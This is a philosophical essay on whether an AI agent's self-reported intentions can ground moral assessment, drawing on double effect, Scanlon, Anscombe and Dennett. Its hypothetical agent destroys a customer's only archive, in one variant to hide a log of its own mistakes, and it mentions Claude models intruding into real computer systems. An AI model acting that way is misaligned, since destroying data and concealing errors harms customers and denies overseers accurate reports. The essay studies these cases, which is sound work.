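# Whether an AI system's self-reported intentions can ground moral assessment of its actions

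## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, often for hours without anyone approving each step. Agents also produce self-reports, which are statements about their own intentions, beliefs, expectations or reasons. These appear in their plans, in the reasoning they write before acting, and in the explanations they give when asked. Developers and investigators have used self-reports to judge what agents did, with mixed results. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own words when it described what they believed during a series of intrusions into real computer systems. Whether self-reported intentions can ground a moral assessment of an agent's actions is partly a question about morality and partly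 a question about evidence. An invented case helps to separate the two questions.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent deletes a large file, which turns out to be the only archive of a customer's records. When the company asks what happened, the agent writes, "I meant only to free space and did not expect anyone to need the file."

The deletion and the loss are the same in each of the following cases, but the verdict seems to change. If the archive held a log of the agent's earlier mistakes, and the agent deleted it so that nobody could read the log, that looks like sabotage. In a second case, the agent had read a note beside the file, "sole copy, do not remove", and deleted the file anyway because it was the largest one on the disk. It did not want the customer to lose anything, but it knew that the customer would. The case is milder if the agent noticed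 that the file might be the only copy and skipped a one-minute check that would have told it, and milder still if the note was there but the agent never opened it. In the last case, the customer had mislabelled the file as a duplicate and every available check would have confirmed the label, so nobody in the agent's position could have known better.

### Intending, foreseeing, recklessness and negligence

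The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, is useful here because it defines these differences exactly. It recognises four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely when causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligent if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the standard that the code expects of people in his situation. The four run from most to least culpable, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, and proof of a more culpable state of mind always suffices where the law requires only a less culpable one. The code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation, so it does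 not make an AI agent liable for anything.

To intend an outcome is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. To foresee an outcome is to expect it, whether or not one aims at it. Recklessness is going ahead despite being aware of a serious and unjustified risk, and negligence is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Foreseeing in this everyday sense is looser than the code's "knowingly", which requires practical certainty. An agent that thought the customer's loss 70 per cent likely foresaw it but did not cause it knowingly.

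The word "intentionally" is best avoided because lawyers and philosophers use it differently. The code treats it as a synonym for "purposely". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. According to that entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. The agent that read the note and deleted the archive is in much the same position.

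The agent's sentence is false in two of the five versions of the story. In the sabotage version, "I meant only to free space" is false. In the version where the agent read the note, that half is true but "did not expect anyone to need it" is false. In the other three, the whole sentence may well be true, because an agent can notice that a loss might happen without expecting it. So even a truthful report of this kind leaves open whether the agent was reckless, negligent or blameless.

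### Two premises

Getting from the agent's sentence to a verdict on the deletion takes two premises:

1. The moral evaluation depends on what the agent intended or foresaw.
2. The agent's report establishes what it intended or foresaw.

Either can fail while the other holds. Suppose engineers could prove that the agent's sentence was true. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences will still count the deletion as wrong. So will someone who holds the agent to a rule such as never deleting a customer's file without confirming a second copy, since the agent did not confirm one. People also blame agents for what they neither intended nor expected. Moral evaluation is mainly concerned with intentional actions, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, but a drunk driver who kills someone by accident is still a proper target of blame.

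The second premise fails if the agent would have written the same thing whatever had gone on inside it. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) gave two reasons to expect this of the language models of the time. The models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their own states, and human raters may then reward some self-descriptions and discourage others. Perez and Long were writing about states such as pain and desire, and they thought that suitable training might make models' reports more reliable. But the worry also applies to the archive, because "I didn't mean to" must be among the most common things people write after an accident, and it is probably also what a rater would like to read.

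### How an agent comes to write and to act

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, first so that it predicts human writing well, then so that it produces the answers and actions that its developers reward.

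Developers turn this into an agent by adding software that scans the output for commands in a fixed format, known as tool calls. A tool call might list the files on a disk or delete one of them. The software runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The text the model writes before it acts or answers is its chain of thought. In the runs Anthropic examined, the models alternated between chain of thought and tool calls, with no human message in between, for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

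The same process therefore produces the plan to delete the archive, the command that deletes it and the later explanation, and the running record, or transcript, holds them in order. When the company asks for an explanation, its question goes at the end of the transcript, and the model computes an answer from the whole transcript because it keeps no separate record. Reprocessing the old text can reproduce much of the original computation, but on long tasks the software may have replaced the early part of the transcript with a summary, and the model then has only the summary of that part.

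### Four kinds of report

A plan that the agent states before acting ("I will delete the three largest files") is useful because anyone can compare it with what the agent then does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman takes an intention to be an attitude that controls conduct, that people tend not to reconsider, and that guides their further reasoning about means. If the agent's stated plan does these things, that is a reason to take it seriously as a statement of intention. But the plan may leave out side effects, such as what the agent expected to happen to the customer when it deleted the files.

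Chain of thought is closer to the action than other kinds of report, and nobody has to ask for it. According to earlier research cited in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model cannot do sufficiently difficult tasks without writing down some of its reasoning. That is an advantage over other kinds of report, but deleting a file is not a difficult task. If the agent's chain of thought never mentions the customer, the agent may have overlooked the risk, or it may have registered the risk without needing to write about it.

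The agent's sentence about the archive is an explanation given after the loss was discovered, in response to questions. People are not especially good at such explanations either. In studies by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), subjects explained their preference for one product by its quality, although all the products were identical and its position seems to have driven the choice. Wilson later accepted that the finding concerns the unconscious sources of decisions, and that people do have privileged access to conscious causes. It is unclear where the line between conscious and unconscious causes would fall for a language model, or whether there is one.

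The company might also ask the agent a hypothetical question, such as "Would you have deleted the file if you had known that it was the only copy?" The answer concerns what the agent is disposed to do, and need not describe anything that happened during the deletion. Philosophers have pointed out that considering a question can lead a person to form a new opinion instead of revealing an old one. Likewise, an agent that writes "No, I would have asked first" may be working out what a careful agent ought to do only as it answers. This kind of report is unusually easy to check, however, because the company can restore the file, tell the agent that it is the only copy, and run the agent again.

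### Four things to assess

"Was it wrong?" can mean several things in the archive case, and the agent's intentions do not matter equally to all of them.

An act is permissible if the agent may do it. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be impermissible to cause that harm intentionally. If the doctrine is right, intention affects permissibility, but it is only one condition among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns against concluding that causing a harm was permissible, or that the agent was not responsible for it, merely because the harm was a side effect. For example, freeing some disk space is a poor reason for destroying a customer's records, even if the agent did not intend to destroy them.

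Blameworthiness is how far the agent deserves blame, which depends a good deal on what it intended, foresaw or ought to have noticed. To deserve any blame, the agent must have moral agency, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. (Whether anyone can wrong or harm the system is a separate question, about moral status.) *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the relevant capacities, and the other that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sides with the sceptics, arguing that the random element in a model's output is not choice and that a model does not own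 its outputs as commitments. If that is right, the agent cannot deserve blame for the archive, so there is no blame for its sentence to excuse.

One can assess an agent's dispositions without taking a side in that dispute. Suppose the agent deletes unfamiliar files without checking them in 40 runs out of 100. That tendency is bad whether or not the agent is a moral agent, and it would be just as bad if every deleted file had turned out to be a duplicate. A single self-report provides little evidence about such a tendency, and the company would learn more from further runs.

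The people involved can also be assessed. Somebody gave the agent permission to delete customer files, and somebody kept a customer's only archive on a disk that an automated process was about to clear. In the Claude intrusions, too, part of the fault lay with the set-up: the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Makers and users are persons in the penal code's sense, and we can ask what each of them intended, foresaw or should have noticed. The agent's statement does not answer those questions. If the agent really could not have known about the archive, the company's conduct deserves a closer look.

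### Evidence of an intention, or what makes it so

An agent's report of an intention can be evidence that the agent had it. The report can also be part of what makes it true that the agent has the intention, as saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes it true that the speaker has promised.

The strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more likely the agent is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent foresaw the loss. If an agent that did not foresee the loss would write the sentence 95 per cent of the time, and an agent that did would write it 90 per cent of the time, then reading it should raise the company's confidence that the agent did not foresee the loss from 50 per cent to about 51 (95 divided by 185). If the second figure were 10 per cent, the company's confidence should rise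 to about 90 per cent. These figures are made up, and assessing a real report would require finding out how often each kind of agent would write it. How sincere or fluent the sentence seems is relevant only so far as it helps to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

Listeners usually skip this calculation with people. They grant a speaker first-person authority, which means they take her word about what she thinks or intends unless they have a special reason to doubt it. One explanation is that she is in a better position to know. Another, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that deference is a rule of the social practice, and that someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood the practice. On the second explanation, the authority of a self-report does not come from better access to the facts, so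 it gives no assurance that the report is accurate.

Some philosophers hold that the link is constitutive, but the direction matters. Sydney Shoemaker argued that for a rational creature with the right concepts, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it. This makes self-knowledge hard to avoid, but it does not mean that someone can acquire a belief by announcing it. Annalisa Coliva holds the converse, that taking oneself to believe something can constitute believing it. Her view is closer to what the agent's defenders would need, but it concerns what someone sincerely takes herself to believe, and a sentence on a screen may not be sincere. Her view also faces difficult cases. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate trusts her mother but accepts her therapist's mistaken claim that she does not, so she sincerely but wrongly ascribes distrust to herself.

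Victoria McGeer has a more practical version of the idea. On her account, people who ascribe an attitude to themselves commit to behaving in ways that fit it, and their statements about themselves are true largely because they then act to make them true. This might work quite well for a plan that the agent states before it touches the disk, provided the plan actually guides its later conduct. It helps much less with the agent's statement, after deleting the archive, that it meant only to free space. The agent could perhaps be more careful with the next file, but it cannot change the deletion to fit what it wrote.

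## Does the rightness of an action depend on what the agent intended?

A report of an intention can settle the moral evaluation of an action only if the intention matters to that evaluation. Philosophers have argued about whether it does since the Middle Ages, using examples of human agents such as soldiers, doctors and a man fighting off an attacker. Hardly any deny that intentions affect how much blame someone deserves. They disagree mostly about whether intentions also affect which acts are permissible. Many people believe that an agent's intention can sometimes make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, which S. Matthew Liao calls the intention principle in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012). The doctrine of double effect is the best-known version of this principle.

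### The conditions of double effect

The doctrine comes from Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence, although scholars disagree about whether he held it in its later form. Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends, and that the intended effect determines what kind of moral act it is. A man who fights off an attacker may intend only to save himself, in which case the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas thought the man still acts unlawfully if he uses more force than he needs or intends to kill. He allowed only soldiers and others with public authority to intend to kill, and thought that even they sin if they act from private hatred.

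Aquinas did not regard lack of intent to kill as a general excuse. In his next article, on accidental killing, he says that someone who causes a death during a lawful activity is innocent if he took due care, but not if he was careless.

Later theologians turned the passage on self-defence into a list of conditions. Joseph Mangan published a standard version in 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. On Mangan's version, a person may do something that he expects to have both a good and a bad effect if four things are true:

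1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. He has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also be willing to run extra risks, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm.

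Only the second condition is directly about the person's state of mind. An observer can often check the others by looking at the act, its effects and the alternatives, without asking the person.

In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on intending an innocent person's death has no exceptions. On a weaker, secular version, a good end may justify causing a harm as a side effect without justifying the same harm as a means. Warren Quinn, who proposed such a version in 1989, distinguished direct agency, in which someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, from indirect agency, in which he intends nothing for them, or nothing that contributes to their harm. Agency can be direct even if the harm itself isn't useful to the agent. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but that it required a larger benefit than indirect agency did.

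### Two bombers

The standard example is a pair of wartime pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Michael Bratman's version, in which both pilots want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and so terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. After much worry, he has concluded that destroying the plant is worth their deaths. Suppose that the same number of children die in either case.

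Terror Bomber fails the second and third conditions because he intends the deaths and uses them to spread terror. Strategic Bomber meets both, and attacking a munitions plant is a legitimate act of war, so whether he may proceed depends on whether the plant is important enough to justify the deaths. The pilots differ in their plans as well as their feelings. If the enemy evacuated the school the night before, Terror Bomber would need a new plan, while Strategic Bomber would be relieved.

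In *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, Harry Gould describes a more closely matched pair of cases. Two planners choose the same military site, one to destroy it and the other to kill the civilians around it. The attacks are materially identical, yet the doctrine of double effect permits the first and forbids the second. Because only the intentions differ, this pair is the purest test of the intention principle, but it is also where the principle is hardest to believe.

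The doctrine is attractive because it allows people to condemn terrorism without condemning all war. McMahan (1994) describes the problem as a choice between pacifism and condoning terrorism. Wars kill innocent people, and those who fight them know that they will. If foreseen killing is as bad as intended killing, then either both seem permissible or neither does. People ordinarily avoid this choice by counting the killing of innocents as terrorism only if the killer intends it.

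However, Strategic Bomber's defence is less complete than philosophers tend to suggest. Customary international law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to warn them unless circumstances rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the usual story includes no warning. If Strategic Bomber could have given one and did not, he may have acted impermissibly even though he intended no deaths.

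Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, see no moral difference between the two pilots. Gould quotes Henry Sidgwick, who proposed that "intention" should cover every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. Both pilots would then intend the deaths, but their plans would still differ. Sidgwick also held that nobody escapes responsibility for a foreseen consequence by pleading that he did not want it. This second claim is more important, and defenders of double effect can accept much of it. They too hold Strategic Bomber responsible for the children's deaths, which is why they require him to have a proportionate reason.

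### Thomson's and Scanlon's objection

One can reject double effect without being a utilitarian. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a dying patient in great pain who wants the only drug that will relieve it, though the drug will also kill him. Thomson thought it absurd that whether the doctor may give the drug should depend on whether she intends to relieve his pain by killing him, or intends only to relieve it and foresees that he will die. A doctor who dislikes her patient and is glad that he will die has a serious moral fault. But T. M. Scanlon says, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, that it does not follow that the patient must wait for a doctor with better intentions.

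Scanlon adapted another of Thomson's examples to war. A commander asks the prime minister whether a raid is permissible if it would destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably undermine public support for the war. The sensible questions are how much the plant matters, how many people will die and whether there is another way. The prime minister would not reply that it depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths or only foresee them. A commander deciding alone should ask the same sensible questions, and he will not find the answers by examining his own intentions.

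If that is right, we need to explain why intention seems to matter so much. Scanlon compares two hospital cases. In the first, the hospital has enough medicine to cure either five patients or a sixth whose illness is more advanced, and everyone agrees that it may treat the five. In the second, the five need organs, and doctors could save them by withholding an available medicine from the sixth, so that he dies soon and his organs can be used. Everyone Scanlon discussed this second case with thought it impermissible to withhold the medicine. The doctors withhold the sixth patient's medicine in both cases, but only in the second do they intend him to die.

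Scanlon thinks this difference is real but does not explain the verdict. On his account, moral principles have exceptions built into them. The requirement to give a patient medicine has an exception when five others need the same medicine, but not when five others need his organs. Withholding the medicine in the second case is therefore wrong whatever the doctors intend. A similar explanation could apply to the bombers. The prohibition on killing civilians might have an exception for proportionate attacks on military targets but none for attacks that help only by spreading terror.

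A philosophy blog post, *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007), extracts a general strategy from Scanlon's argument. The strategy is to take an impermissible act, replace the bad intention with mere negligence, and check whether the act is still impermissible. For example, buying poison for a neighbour is wrong if you have good grounds for believing that he is trying to kill his wife, even if you bear her no ill will. This strategy works for many examples, but it doesn't refute the intention principle, because an act can be wrong for two reasons at once. To refute the principle, one would need to look at acts that are permissible on the facts and ask whether adding a bad intention ever makes them impermissible.

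Thomson offers a different kind of counterexample. Many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In her Loop case, the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless hitting the one person stops it. Diverting it still seems permissible, although the collision is now apparently a means of saving the five. Frances Kamm questions whether the collision is a means. In her view, someone can act only because a result will follow without intending that result.

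### Permissibility and meaning

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, develops the objection into a general theory. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, sets out the theory's main distinction. Someone deciding what to do asks whether the act is permissible. A critic may also ask whether the person took the right considerations into account, which depends on what the person saw as reasons. Suppose someone breaks a promise for selfish reasons. A critic can fault him for deciding selfishly, but the act is normally wrong just because he had promised.

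The critic's question concerns what Scanlon calls the meaning of an act, which is roughly the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he did. A permissible act can still have an objectionable meaning. *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, Gibbard's review of the book, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the publicity. The tyrant does what is morally required, but not for the reasons that make it required. In one of Scanlon's examples, a mafioso decides on a whim to pay for his dinner. He owes the money, so paying is permissible, but his reasons show no respect for the restaurant owner.

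People can cite their intentions to excuse an action or to show that it was permissible, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, points out that an excuse reduces or removes a person's fault for doing something he ought not to have done. Someone who is permitted to act needs no excuse. "I didn't mean to" is usually an excuse, whereas Strategic Bomber's claim that he intends no deaths is supposed to help show that he may bomb the plant, so the two claims need different support.

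Scanlon allows that intention can be relevant to permissibility derivatively, because of some more basic requirement. If someone breaks a promise in order to harm you, his aim makes further harm more likely. If a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health so as to inherit her money, he wrongs her by misleading her about his reasons. His intention matters here only because morality forbids deceiving people and taking advantage of their mistakes. Anton Markoč (2016) similarly argues in his doctoral dissertation that intentions are never in themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden.

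### Replies to the objection

Liao argues that Thomson's, Kamm's and Scanlon's cases contain confounding factors that undermine their force against the intention principle. The example of the dying patient certainly contains one. The patient wants the drug, and an earlier death may be better for him. If so, his death is a benefit, and double effect does not apply because it concerns harms. Scanlon saw that this might explain the reaction to Thomson's case, and he offered the case of the prime minister and the raid to avoid the problem. A defender of the doctrine therefore needs a different response to that case.

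The prime minister's reply may sound odd for a reason unrelated to permissibility. The commander cannot look up his intention before he decides on a raid, because in deciding he also settles what the raid is for. If he had proposed to keep bombing until the civilians were demoralized, it would be natural to object to that purpose. This weakens the argument from oddness but gives little support to double effect, because the two purposes lead to different conduct, such as whether the bombers return once the plant is destroyed. Scanlon already accepts that intentions matter as predictions of conduct.

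Matthew Hanser has argued that judgments of permissibility are ultimately about someone's acting for a particular reason. Beliefs offer a parallel. The evidence may justify believing that a defendant is guilty, even though a juror who believes it out of prejudice is not justified. Likewise, it may be permissible to bomb the plant, even though a pilot who bombs it in order to kill the children does not act permissibly. This reply succeeds against the claim that intentions reflect only on the person and never on what he did. It is less effective against Scanlon's main point, because it gives the pilot no reason to stay at home. If the raid ought to go ahead and he is the only pilot, he ought to fly it. Scanlon would say that the raid was permissible and its meaning appalling, so the two sides seem to disagree only about the word "permissible".

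Another way to save the doctrine, roughly the one William FitzPatrick has defended, is to set aside what the particular agent intended. An act passes the test if it serves some sufficiently good end that a person could pursue without intending the harm. The malicious doctor may then give the drug, since relieving the pain justifies it. Bombing a school with no military target nearby is still forbidden, because nobody could justify it without appealing to the effects of the deaths. This version avoids Thomson's and Scanlon's objection entirely. But it makes the agent's actual intention irrelevant to permissibility, so asking the agent what he intended doesn't help settle whether the act was permissible.

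The Loop case needs a different reply, which weaker versions of the doctrine can supply. Ralph Wedgwood, for instance, holds that an expected harm counts more heavily against an act if the agent intends it. On this view, turning the trolley can be permissible, because saving five lives may outweigh even an intended death. A traditional Catholic who allows no exceptions must either condemn turning the trolley or deny that the person's death is intended. Neither view, as described here, answers the prime minister case, where the question is whether intention should count at all.

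Lillehammer gives the most persuasive examples against the general claim that intention never matters in itself. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you were thrown out of the first round of a talent contest. This is true and they would have found out eventually, but I say it just to humiliate you. The act seems wrong because I am deliberately humiliating you. Scanlon could reply that my reasons might show that I am a bully who will do worse, that I might be exploiting your vulnerability, or that my aim might make the act worse without making it impermissible. Lillehammer considers these replies and finds none convincing, because the intention is part of what makes the act a humiliation and most people would look for no deeper explanation. He adds that you might be so used to my bullying that you are indifferent to it, and still think I have wronged you.

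He also describes a punitive bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them, rather than as a means of winning or as a side effect. One could think this impermissible even if terror bombing and strategic bombing were morally equivalent. These cases concern harm that someone seeks as an end, so they don't settle whether causing harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Double effect depends on that distinction, and it is the one Scanlon attacks most effectively. As Lillehammer concedes, someone could give up double effect and still think that malice makes some acts impermissible.

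Karol Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, mostly sides with Scanlon. He considers Scanlon's separation of permissibility, meaning and blame a viable alternative to the doctrine, though he thinks the critique may overlook the doctrine's practical usefulness in particular dilemmas. Scanlon's alternative has a gap, because it requires people to know which exceptions their principles contain, and Scanlon admits that they often cannot spell these out without relying on judgement.

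### The closeness problem

Even if intention matters to permissibility, we still have to say which effects a person intends, and a clever enough description can make almost any harm look like a side effect. Terror Bomber might say that he doesn't need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war is over, and that he would be glad if they turned out to be alive afterwards. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the chosen means that it is hard to separate the two.

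*Plans and their Accomplishment*, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, argues that the bomber intends the civilians' deaths because his chosen way of making them seem dead is to kill them. The paper then gives a case that this answer does not cover. An eccentric magnate who always tells the truth promises you billions for famine relief, enough to save a million lives, if you sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You kill him, and at your trial you say that you intended only to kill a mammal. It made no difference to your plan that he was human.

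The defence is outrageous even though you are telling the truth. Your plan really did call for a mammal, and the jury might believe everything you say about your reasoning. They would still have to decide whether someone who knowingly shoots a man under the description "mammal" intends to kill a human being, and more candour from you would not help them decide.

Antony Duff, whom Gould quotes, thinks logic limits what people can leave out of such descriptions. It would be absurd to say that someone intended to cut off a living person's head but not to kill him. This rules out the crudest evasions but does not settle cases in which the means and the harm are less closely connected. Theologians have long disputed one such case. In Catholic teaching, a doctor may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb to save her life, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but may not perform an abortion to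 save her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could describe the death as a regretted side effect in both cases, or as part of the means in both, and that no clear resolution has emerged.

Quinn's version of the doctrine is partly a response to the problem. He counts your agency as direct if you deliberately involved the zookeeper in your plan and his involvement served your purpose, whether or not his being human, or even his death, was useful to you. But direct agency then includes a lot of conduct that seems justified. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation deliberately subjects the patient to it in order to save him, and if it kills him, she cannot say that what she intended played no part in his death. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body as a shield. If these acts are permissible, it cannot be because the harm was merely a side effect.

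Outside observers have no neutral way to separate what an agent intended from what it merely foresaw, either. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who divert a trolley towards a workman, one to save five others and the other to spare a rare wildflower. Those who say that only the second intended the workman's death may be letting their moral verdict decide what the intention was. If so, they cannot then use the intention to support the verdict. Any usable test of intention, including the formal ones computer scientists have proposed, would have to avoid this circularity.

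### Directing the intention

An older complaint is that double effect invites people to choose a convenient intention. Blaise Pascal made it famous in his *Provincial Letters*, a satire on Jesuit moral theology. In the seventh letter, dated April 1656, a Jesuit explains the method of "directing the intention". When the fathers cannot stop a man from doing something forbidden, they teach him to do it for a permissible purpose. A man who has been slapped may not strike back for revenge, but he may do so, even with a sword, to protect his honour. One of the Jesuit's authorities permits a duel without calling it one, by saying that a man who has been challenged may stroll in the field at the appointed time and defend himself if the other man attacks. Others let him accept the challenge outright, or even send one, provided that his purpose is to protect something such as his honour or his property.

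Pascal's letters are not a fair survey of what Jesuits taught, because the Jesuit in them is a comic invention and Pascal was an opponent who chose the worst passages he could find. But the objection does not depend on the letters being fair. If a man can acquire a lawful intention just by proposing one to himself, nearly any act is permitted to him. The method excludes only someone who insists on doing evil for its own sake, an exclusion that Pascal's Jesuit presents as a point in its favor.

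Three centuries later Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who defended double effect, argued in *War and Murder* (1961) that philosophers and theologians since the seventeenth century had gone wrong by treating an intention as an interior act of the mind that a person can produce at will. On that view, you can make an action lawful just by making "a little speech to yourself" that begins "What I mean to be doing is". A servant could then hold the ladder for his burglar master, provided he was only trying to keep his job, and a devout bomber could obliterate a city and count the civilian deaths as accidental.

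Anscombe thought this was nonsense because people intend the means they choose as well as the ends. If the bomber plans to force a surrender by killing the inhabitants, he intends to kill them, whatever he tells himself in the cockpit. She applied the same standard to killing she thought lawful. Soldiers who shoot to kill in a just war choose their enemies' deaths as a means, and she dismissed the suggestion that they should kill without intending to. But she thought some foreseen consequences were plainly unintended. Someone who goes to prison rather than do wrong does not intend to lose his job, even if he knows he will.

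The bomber in her example need not be a hypocrite. He may believe his little speech, pray for the victims and wish that there were another way. Regret does not show that he did not intend the deaths, since a surgeon can regret an amputation that she certainly intends. His sincerity shows at most what he believes about his intention, and he can be wrong about that if he has the wrong idea of what an intention is. (Anscombe also had an account of how people ordinarily know what they are doing, which does not make them infallible about it.)

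A resolution can still make a difference. A commander who decides not to aim at civilians may then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the school is empty or call off the raid when he learns that the plant has moved. In that case he has changed his intention, because he has changed his plan. If he would drop the same bombs in the same place at the same time whatever happened to the plant, the resolution has probably changed only how he describes the raid. Walzer's requirement helps here because a willingness to accept risk for the sake of the civilians is much harder to fake than a description.

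Scanlon starts from a similar thought but draws a very different conclusion. He argues that people cannot simply choose their ends, because they can adopt an end only if they see some reason for it, and they cannot choose what to see as a reason. Since permissibility concerns options people can choose between, he infers that someone who does the right thing for the wrong reason acts permissibly. Lillehammer objects that people do not choose their means arbitrarily either. They have to judge that there is sufficient reason to take them, so Scanlon's argument risks implying that no action taken as a means can be impermissible. The objection seems right. People cannot change their intentions by making speeches, but this shows only that making a speech does not make an action permissible. Intentions may still be relevant to permissibility.

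### Where intention matters

Philosophers disagree about what role intention plays in permissibility. Utilitarians give it no independent role, Scanlon and Markoč give it only a derivative one, and defenders of double effect treat it as one condition among several. The intention principle is most plausible where the aim is part of what the act is, as in deliberate humiliation, or where the agent wants the harm for its own sake. It is much less plausible where the agent wants something good and the only question is whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Even a defender of double effect who knew that Strategic Bomber intended no deaths would need to know how important the plant was and whether the bomber could have warned the school.

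On blame, however, Scanlon, Thomson, Markoč and their opponents all accept that a person's reasons affect how we should judge him. The doctor who relishes her patient's death can be criticized even if she was right to give the drug. The agreement is firmest about ultimate ends. Jonathan Bennett doubted that we learn anything more about a person from whether he used a harm as a means or merely put up with it, and Scanlon concedes that we may not. People can also be to blame without having a bad intention, since Sidgwick held them responsible for what they foresee and Aquinas for deaths they caused through carelessness.

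On nearly every view, intentions also matter when we assess a person's dispositions, because they help predict what the person will do next. The malicious doctor may do no harm today, but a hospital that knew her reasons would be foolish to let her choose the next patient's treatment.

An agent's intention can also affect what other people should do. A man who buys poison for his neighbour has to consider what the neighbour wants it for. This is true even if Scanlon is entirely right, because for the buyer the neighbour's intention is one of the facts of the situation. If the neighbour says he wants it to kill rats, the buyer still has to decide whether to believe him.

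## Does an AI system have intentions, and does its word settle what they are?

People can't safely assume that an AI agent has a purpose or knows what that purpose is, whereas the man who buys poison for his neighbour can assume both about the neighbour. Some philosophers think an AI agent has intentions if people can predict what it does by attributing intentions to it. Others think it has no intentions of its own, and a third group thinks people can evaluate its conduct whether or not it has them.

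### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the thing's physical state. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, by working out what it should believe, given its situation, and what it should want, given its purpose, and then predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing a chess computer cannot follow its calculations, but she can expect it to respond when she threatens its queen.

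On Dennett's view, such systems really have beliefs and desires because the intentional stance reliably predicts their behaviour across a wide range of situations, and having beliefs and desires consists in nothing more than being predictable in this way. Suppose the agent in the archive case deleted the file to hide the log of its mistakes. We would then expect it to delete a small backup of the log as well, and to ignore larger files that don't record its mistakes. If it was trying to free space, we would expect it to delete the larger files and leave the small backup. If tests show the first pattern, then on Dennett's view the agent was trying to hide its mistakes, whatever may be true of its inner life.

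People often take the stance with much less care. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an animation by Heider and Simmel, whose viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Users of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression quickly disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. The review replies that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the illusion. That is a good reply to anyone who treats this impression as evidence of a mind. Dennett's test is harder to pass because the attribution has to predict what the system will do when someone changes its situation, and supposing that a cartoon triangle is afraid doesn't help anyone predict anything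 new about it.

The second premise is more controversial. It implies that if two attributions predict an agent's behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. For example, "it wants to free space" and "it wants the company to approve of its work" might lead to the same predictions in every situation anyone can devise. Dennett accepted this indeterminacy, but it poses a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect, which may need to distinguish means from side effects more finely than behaviour allows.

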